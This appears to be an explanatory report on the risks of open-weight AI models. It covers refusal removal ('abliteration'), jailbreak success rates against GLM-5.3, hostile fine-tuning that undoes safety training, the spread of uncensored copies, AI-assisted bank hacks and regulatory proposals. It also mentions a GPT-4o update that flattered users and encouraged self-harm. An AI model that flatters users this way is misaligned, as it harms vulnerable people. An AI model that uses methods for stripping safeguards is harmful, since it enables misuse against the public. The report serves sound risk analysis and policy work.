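The gap also depends on how much computation the frontier model uses. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46, which is better than Opus at its lowest setting but worse than Opus at its highest. Open-weight models are not always cheaper, however. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a cost of $2.11 per task on the previous version of the index, partly because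 Kimi generated 150 million tokens, compared with 87 million for the median model.

Where open-weight models are much cheaper, repeated attempts can make up for low reliability. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This works for a program that tests can check, but not for a tax return or a refund, where the user may not recognize the successful attempt and the failed ones may already have done harm.

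## Which safeguards survive outside the developer's control

Some of the developer's safeguards come with the weights, but whoever has the file can often remove them. A company that serves a frontier system can notice a customer who retries a harmful request a hundred times and close the account, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model can retry as often as the hardware allows.

### Where each safeguard sits

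| Location | Example | What happens in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out papers on dangerous viruses | It remains until someone supplies the missing material |
| Weights | Trained refusal, unlearning | It remains, but anyone can edit or train it away |
| Surrounding system | Filters, monitoring | It is absent unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Accounts | Identity checks, bans, special access for vetted users | It is absent |
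| Licence and law | A ban on using the model to write malware | It still applies, but the developer can't see who breaks it |

Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a company that runs a chatbot for its customers has good reason to use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can switch the filter off.

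When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, only one of the three safeguards it had described went with them. In August 2026 the company judged the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the safeguards Z.ai said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Request screening and monitoring run on a server, so people who downloaded the weights got only the trained refusals.

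GLM-5.3's refusals were weak. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed on Claude (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. They tested Claude with its safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its resistance came from the model's weights and how much from any filters around them.

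### No recall, and nobody watching

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected file, but everyone with the old one would have to hear about it and replace it. People who had made quantized, merged or fine-tuned copies would also have to remake them from the new weights.

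The developer of a served model can also fix weaknesses that outsiders report. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and it can then change the filters for all customers at once. When a researcher publishes a similar weakness in a downloadable model, the developer can fix the next release, but attackers can keep exploiting it in existing copies.

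Incidents are hard to notice when a model runs outside the developer's control. The developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't look for patterns of misuse across accounts, and the website that hosts the file records only the download. The person running the model can see the requests, but is unlikely to report their own misuse. A scam victim usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the messages.

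Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user and hides the totals for some repositories (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*). Some developers require a login to download a model, but third parties can repost it without one. Commercial hosts could monitor their customers, but they rarely offered models with refusal removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts.

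Local servers can also end up open to the internet. A program such as Ollama answers requests from other software, and if the person running it exposes that connection without a password, strangers can use the model without an account. That person may keep no record of what the strangers ask. Counts of modified models on Hugging Face don't measure how many such servers exist.

Researchers are developing ways to trace models after release. One approach hides a statistical signal in the generated text, but the user can replace the software that adds it. Other methods put a mark in the weights, or compare two files' weights to see whether one model was derived from the other. These methods can help establish where a suspicious file came from, but an investigator first needs the file, or at least access to the running model.

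A developer's best chance to observe real use is therefore before it releases the weights. Z.ai had two weeks to do so, and Moonshot served Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights. A developer could extend this period by keeping some layers on its own server, but attackers can reconstruct the hidden portion if it is small, and every new token requires an exchange with the server. Encrypted models that need the developer's help to run are even less practical. According to Casper and colleagues, existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the 31 billion in an ordinary local model.

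### What users gain from the same lack of control

A clinic that runs a local model keeps the version it tested until it decides to change it, and the developer can't withdraw that version. By contrast, OpenAI's faulty update reached ChatGPT users without their doing anything. Running the model locally also keeps patient records away from AI companies, but it prevents those companies from monitoring the model for misuse.

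Outside researchers also benefit from open weights. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek-R1, which let independent groups study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of what is known about modified copies depends on public weights. Kaya, for example, needed the original model's weights to reverse the rounding error in a quantized copy, and a company's text-only service would not have provided them.

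An organization can also build its own protections around a local model, such as logs, filters and limits on what an agent may delete. These work well against accidents and misuse by the organization's own staff or customers, but they don't restrain someone who sets up a model to misuse it, because that person can leave them out.

### Training that resists tampering

A copy of the model keeps only the weights and the effects of the training data, so some researchers try to make trained safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates attacks during training. It fine-tunes the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.

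According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning. Researchers who propose more resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these methods, the best ones withstand several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other, since one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. The more resistant methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

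Several hundred training steps would delay a determined attacker only briefly. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how big. The cost has been low for larger models too. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of a 70-billion-parameter model's protections for under $200 using 2024 technology.

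Most tests of tamper resistance use only fine-tuning. People can also edit the weights directly, merge the model with another or quantize it. A defence that survives one kind of change can fail against a different one. For instance, unlearning that works at full precision sometimes fails after the model is quantized to 4 bits.

Developers rarely publish evidence on which safeguards survive outside their control. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the effects of hostile fine-tuning before release. For other models, the developer's reported refusal rate describes the original model and doesn't show how quickly someone could lower that rate.

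### Leaving dangerous material out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can uncover it. Filtering the training data aims to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for the training itself. The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best tamper-resistant training. The filter also discarded many harmless documents.

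The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant textbook or paper into its prompt. Someone with a local copy can attach a search tool that supplies such documents automatically, with no filter to block them. These documents may not fully replace what the model never learned. Human experts search their field better than beginners, and the same could be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

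Filtering doesn't always work even as a first barrier. An attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering worked best when developers removed a whole technical field, and less well on narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as writing toxic text.

Hacking is particularly difficult to filter out of training data because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, describes how Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of the model's training, the mid-training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts.

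Moonshot tested two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the released one, whose hacking skills it says it cut, and one without the cuts. The tests used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for its previous model, Kimi K3 (33.3%), and for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (85.7%).

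Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from Kimi K3's. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That fraction somewhat understates their effect, because the score without them, 90.5%, is close to the maximum. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the released model still solved 81% of the tasks, and AISI later found that it matched a closed model from June on simulated network attacks.

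The modest result is weak evidence against filtering in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base as Kimi K3, so the cuts probably left in place whatever the base had learned about hacking in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data itself. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with a model that anyone can download. The two scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them, and someone could fine-tune the released one on security tasks to recover some of the difference.

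### How models with refusal removed spread

The 10a Labs study *Uncensored Open-weight Models* traced models with refusal removed from the people who make them to the programs that use them. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories, dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original models with refusal removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 sets of harmful training data.

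There are on average 2.4 compressed copies of each original. The accounts that remove refusal are mostly different from those that repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts published originals; 61% of them published only one, and fewer than a quarter also repackaged models. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated conversion service.

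Deleting an original leaves these copies in place, under other accounts, in other formats and often on other sites. The number of copies per original varies widely, though. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9 copies per original. Removing an obscure model may therefore take the only copy off the site, while the models people most want are likely to have several other copies.

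A platform could have more effect by acting against the repackagers. After the researchers collected their data, the second-largest account and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face. The study concludes that those models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many can still be found. Anyone who has the original model can also quickly convert it again, so another account could replace much of what a takedown removes.

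The supply of originals has grown faster since November 2025, when a new tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. Producers published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Programmers' choices seem to depend more on convenience than on the number of models available. The researchers found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended a model with refusal removed. One model family powered 30% of them, largely because Ollama offers it in its default catalogue. New programs were already appearing more often in mid-2025, before the removal tool came out. The AI classifier labelled 25% of the programs explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but no human checked its labels. The study also leaves out private repositories, self-hosted servers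 and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee.

Other counts use different definitions, so they can't be compared to show a trend. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories in 2025 using a keyword list that included "roleplay", a term that can also match models that still refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". That is fewer than the 12,360 repositories in the March count, probably because many uploaders don't use these tags.

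Most of the modified models work as labeled. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion, so people don't need expensive hardware to run a model that rarely refuses.

The difference was even starker in a counter-terrorism benchmark, though it included only two modified models. In its July 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism sent single requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The two copies with refusal removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Overall, the models fully refused 57%. Not all of the unmodified open-weight models did badly. Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, and Claude ranked as the two safest models. Before anyone changes its weights, an open-weight model can therefore refuse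 as reliably as a closed one, at least on plain requests.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy restricts material that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, or that generates malicious code, according to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The company can also restrict other models case by case. In ConductAtlas's reading, the policy doesn't define the criteria or process for these decisions.

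The policy is hard to apply to a model that doesn't refuse requests, because the same model can be used to write malware or to help a defender analyse it. The uploader's description may matter as much as the weights. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site, with conditions that people had to accept before downloading. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts were still openly advertising models for attacks, and Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

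The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is different. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same reporting, says that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a widely used tool for removing refusal, attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Woodward agrees that such models help defenders investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, would like people to be able to customize models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

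Stricter rules on one site can push models to another. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that depict real people, and its users organized to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that these users uploaded the files to Hugging Face. Files that clearly violate a site's rules can also remain available elsewhere after the site removes them. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five files that carried malicious software, some of them advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that one copy was still available on Ollama.

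## How much risk modified copies add, and who answers for them

Nobody can withdraw a modified copy that is already on thousands of computers. How much that matters depends on what the people who have it could have done without it. Defenders of open release therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Their argument runs roughly like this:

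1. Serious misuse needs a capable model.
2. Open-weight models and their copies trail the models that already exist.
3. Defenders can use the delay to prepare.
4. A new open-weight release therefore adds little risk.

A simple formula for the added harm is

ΔH = h × (N1 × s1 − N0 × s0)

where h is the harm done by one successful misuse, N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the release. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a kind of fraud and 2% succeed. If a release raises the success rate to 2.5%, it adds 5 successful frauds. If it also tempts another 200 people to try, it adds 10. The argument above is mostly about s, but a free, private model that never refuses can also increase N.

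### Misuse that needs little capability

Capability matters much more for breaking into a well-defended network than for writing scam messages or abusive role-play, which small models can do. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. A company that serves an image model can block such requests, so people who want these images have reason to choose a modified copy even if its pictures are worse. The capability gap between open-weight and frontier models therefore does little to limit this kind of harm.

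For harms that do need capability, tests should use the most dangerous copy someone could make. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, and described the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For biology, its researchers gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed systems.

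The resulting copies were weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

A comparison with o3 alone would not have justified the release. OpenAI could filter requests to o3 and ban accounts, so even a weaker gpt-oss copy might be more useful to someone o3 would refuse. The conclusion is more convincing because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. If that rating was right, the copies were not very dangerous in absolute terms. However, OpenAI was judging its own product and tested only two kinds of harm.

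### A model can exist without being available

The gpt-oss result is now mainly of historical interest, because open-weight models have become much more capable. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describe this change in a joint November report. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. The committees put the computing cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

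The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. But they compare a Chinese model with one five months older, which supports a lag shorter than six months, not the claim that Chinese models have caught up.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the marginal-risk argument. Mythos Preview already existed when Zhipu released its model, but only approved organizations could use it. The added risk from criminal use should be measured against the best model a criminal could actually get to help, which may be an older open-weight model or a served model with its filters bypassed. By that measure, the release added more risk than a comparison with Mythos Preview would suggest.

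Few people can run the largest models themselves, which limits the added risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that misuse of these models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. But they point out that one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users then need only enough hardware, or a host willing to run the copy. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

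### Time to prepare

The UK's AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed systems have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to those systems can find and fix flaws before others get the same ability without safeguards. In July, AISI estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months. It cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The September result suggests that one open-weight model soon made a similar jump in exploit building.

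Preparation time protects only those who use it. Suppose a software maker with early access needs two months to find and fix a flaw, and its customers take another four to install the fix. A five-month preparation period would end before many customers were protected, and old equipment that no longer gets updates would stay vulnerable. Each jump in frontier capability also starts a new preparation period, so defenders have to repeat the work.

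Patching also does nothing to stop harms such as convincing scam messages and abusive images, which have no equivalent fix. The premise about preparation time is strongest for hacking, where defenders can patch software, but even there it depends on who gets early access.

### Small additions that accumulate

Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that a series of releases can add substantial risk even if each adds little. In the fraud example, suppose five successive releases each raise the success rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 4.5%. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and finds 5 more successful frauds per 1,000 attempts, but together the five releases add 25. If each developer had compared its model only with a stronger closed one, all five might have reported no added risk.

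Defenders of open release can answer that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model the next month. That may be true of any single decision, but every developer can make the same argument, and the total risk still grows. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend and adjust their release thresholds. Developers could also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a particular date, in addition to current ones.

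### Evidence of real misuse

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for models without safeguards by linking 17,104 language models on Hugging Face to the models and datasets they were made from. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models, they used a program to infer which of the others were probably uncensored too, and it identified 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 4%.

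They then looked for applications that used these models, and found 52 web applications through seven directories of AI tools and another 229 programs on GitHub. The web applications offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat, help with hacking and malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

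These numbers are better evidence of supply than of harm. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads, but it is an ordinary pretrained model that never had safeguards to remove. Many of the applications serve adults who want sexual fiction, and 32 forum listings is a small number. Marginal risk also depends on what the users would have done without these models, which the study doesn't establish.

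A series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source tool that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran it mainly on the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The House committees present the case as an early warning about Chinese models.

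The ARTEX attack on South Korean banks is weak evidence about downloaded or modified copies. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to hosted models. If so, the attacker didn't need to have a copy of the weights, and whoever ran the servers could have monitored the requests. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, a closed model, and so was not relying on open weights alone. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second, similar campaign in which spies used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

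In February, Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded that there are many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Researchers have to rely on capability tests and forecasts for the most serious harms. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, makes nine predictions about how such an attack might happen and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it.

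Modified copies clearly add to the supply of abusive images and uncensored chat services. But the case that they add a growing risk of hacking is based mainly on their performance in tests, since the best-documented attacks probably used hosted models.

### Accidents with degraded copies

An organization can also cause harm by trusting a copy that is worse than the organization believes. A weaker copy usually poses more risk from accidents, though less from misuse. Accident risk should also be compared with a different baseline, which is what the organization would otherwise have used. If that is a better model or a person, the copy's errors count as added risk.

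Small increases in error rates matter at scale. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. One extra error per thousand summaries would mean 250 more errors every day. These figures don't suggest that Airbnb's version is faulty, and most errors in a support summary are easy to correct. The same error rate would matter more in medical notes or loan decisions, particularly if nobody reads the output before acting on it.

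Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can cause related failures in many products at once. If a thousand clinics use the same faulty conversion, for instance, their models will make similar mistakes, and staff who ask another clinic for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

### The benefits of open weights

The marginal-risk argument is only about harms, but most people who favour open release also cite benefits. Besides privacy and outside research, Tse and colleagues list security work on defenders' own machines, models adapted to languages that large companies neglect, and the spread of control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. According to them, the *International AI Safety Report* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

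Many of the benefits of open weights don't require immediate release to everyone. A developer can give researchers and security teams access first and publish the weights later. Waiting too long is also easier to correct than publishing too early, because a developer can't take back published weights.

Staged access, however, requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a university in a poor country may be left out. Approved access through a company's server also lacks the privacy and stability of a local copy. Staged access is therefore a good substitute for open release when people need to test a model or do urgent security work, but a poor one when they need privacy and independence. It best suits models with dangerous new abilities. Delaying the release of a small model achieves much less when many published models are already more capable.

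### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of the training data. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which a modification meets if it uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

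Hardly any modified copy comes close. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so the total is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.4 × 10^24 operations, and a third of it is 1.8 × 10^24. A clinic that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses about 1.8 × 10^19 operations. The table compares this with other changes to the same model, using rough figures.

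| Change | Operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | at the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 | 100,000 |
| Quantizing with a small set of sample text | under 10^17 | more than 10 million |
| Averaging three fine-tuned versions | about 10^11 | more than 10 trillion |

Even a chain of a hundred such fine-tunes would use only a thousandth of the threshold. Modifiers often can't find out how much computing power the original model took, in which case the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed amount, which is 10^23 operations for a model of this size. The clinic's fine-tune would still use only about 1/1,850 of that threshold.

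The threshold is based on computing power, but the changes that weaken safety most need very little of it. Someone who removes a model's refusals uses far less than the clinic does. The Commission called the threshold indicative, and its guidelines don't bind the courts, so a regulator could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. That argument would be easier to make about a very capable model than about a small one.

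Lowering the threshold far enough to cover refusal removal would also cover the clinic and almost everyone else who adapts a model, including the makers of hundreds of thousands of harmless copies. A rule based on a modification's effects would target the right people better, but somebody would have to test the copies.

### American proposals

Current US federal policy concentrates on models before release. According to CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary review framework by August 1. It also told them to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The review would test a participating developer's original model, but not the copies other people make later. The agreements between the government's testing centre and the major AI companies cover hacking and biological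 and chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* objects that no one plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general.

The House committees are more concerned with where models come from. They compare Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They note that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it harder to find than network equipment. DoorDash told them that replacing one embedded model could take six months, although it could replace most of the others more easily.

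The committees recommend an American open-weight program, systematic tests of Chinese models, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). American companies are currently allowed to use Chinese models, although some government departments have banned them, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot in July.

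A bill of materials would help most with modified copies, because it would show a buyer that a product contains, for example, a 4-bit version of a fine-tuned Qwen model. Its accuracy would depend on records of which model each copy was made from and how it was changed, and these are often missing.

A ban based on nationality would not solve the other problems. An American model loses its refusals as easily as a Chinese one, and a faulty conversion does the same damage to either. The committees also worry about behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, which a copy could inherit from its parent. Their recommendation for systematic testing of Chinese models addresses that concern more directly than a ban would.

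### Licences and voluntary frameworks

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it doesn't detect them. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open-source uncensored models behind the web applications they studied were used in breach of their licences. A permissive licence such as MIT has few conditions to break and disclaims any warranty.

Companies that use these models may therefore have nobody to turn to when something goes wrong. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Some new licences do require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The committees see this as a way to make money from dependence, but a paid contract could also give the customer promises about support and known faults.

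Tse and colleagues' framework is among the most detailed attempts to set rules for open releases. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, wrote it with Z.ai. Under the framework, developers should judge a release by where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what someone could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The limit on dangerous capability is stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Developers should also attack their own model before release, including by fine-tuning, merging and quantizing it.

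The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone, it suspends the release.

The framework gives no numerical limits, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty. The framework cites it as an example of staged release, but once Z.ai published the full weights, the model had to meet the green-zone condition that even its modified versions pose an acceptable risk. Whether it does is open to dispute, given what the House committees report about its hacking ability and the cost of removing its safeguards.

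The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models well below that frontier need only simplified evaluation. If the frontier keeps advancing, a model as strong as Mythos Preview could soon qualify for simplified evaluation, even though it would be just as capable of hacking a bank. The framework's fixed red lines and its advice to review cumulative risk are meant to prevent this, but they work only if developers apply them to their own products.

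### Who is left responsible

Each party controls only part of what happens to a copy.

| Party | What it controls | Main rules it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, tests, timing of release | EU provider duties; voluntary review in the United States |
| Modifier | The change and the record of it | The original's licence; EU provider duties above the threshold |
| Website that hosts the file | How easily people find it | Its own content policy and laws on illegal material |
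| Organization that uses the copy | Testing, filters, what the copy may do | Contracts and the laws of its own field |
| Person who misuses it | Whether to do so | Criminal law |

The organization that uses the copy bears most of the practical responsibility for accidents. It chose the file, knows what the job requires, and can compare the copy with the original before relying on it. An uploader who hid a known fault would share the blame, but many uploaders are anonymous hobbyists who promised nothing and couldn't pay for the damage.

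Someone who deliberately uses a modified model to commit a crime is responsible for it, but investigators may never find that person. The responsibility of the developer and of whoever modified the model is less clear. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after its release, and Casper and colleagues add that long chains of modification across several countries make this harder to decide. A developer can blame whoever removed the safeguards, and that person can blame whoever committed the crime.

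People who favour open release would mostly regulate harmful use and leave publication unrestricted unless a model clearly adds risk. They would also help defenders use the same models. This approach protects clinics and hobbyists, but it relies on catching criminals whose use nobody monitors. People more worried about misuse would act before models spread, through tests of the most dangerous copy someone could make, staged release, and identity checks on websites that distribute powerful models. However, a developer or website in another country could ignore these measures.
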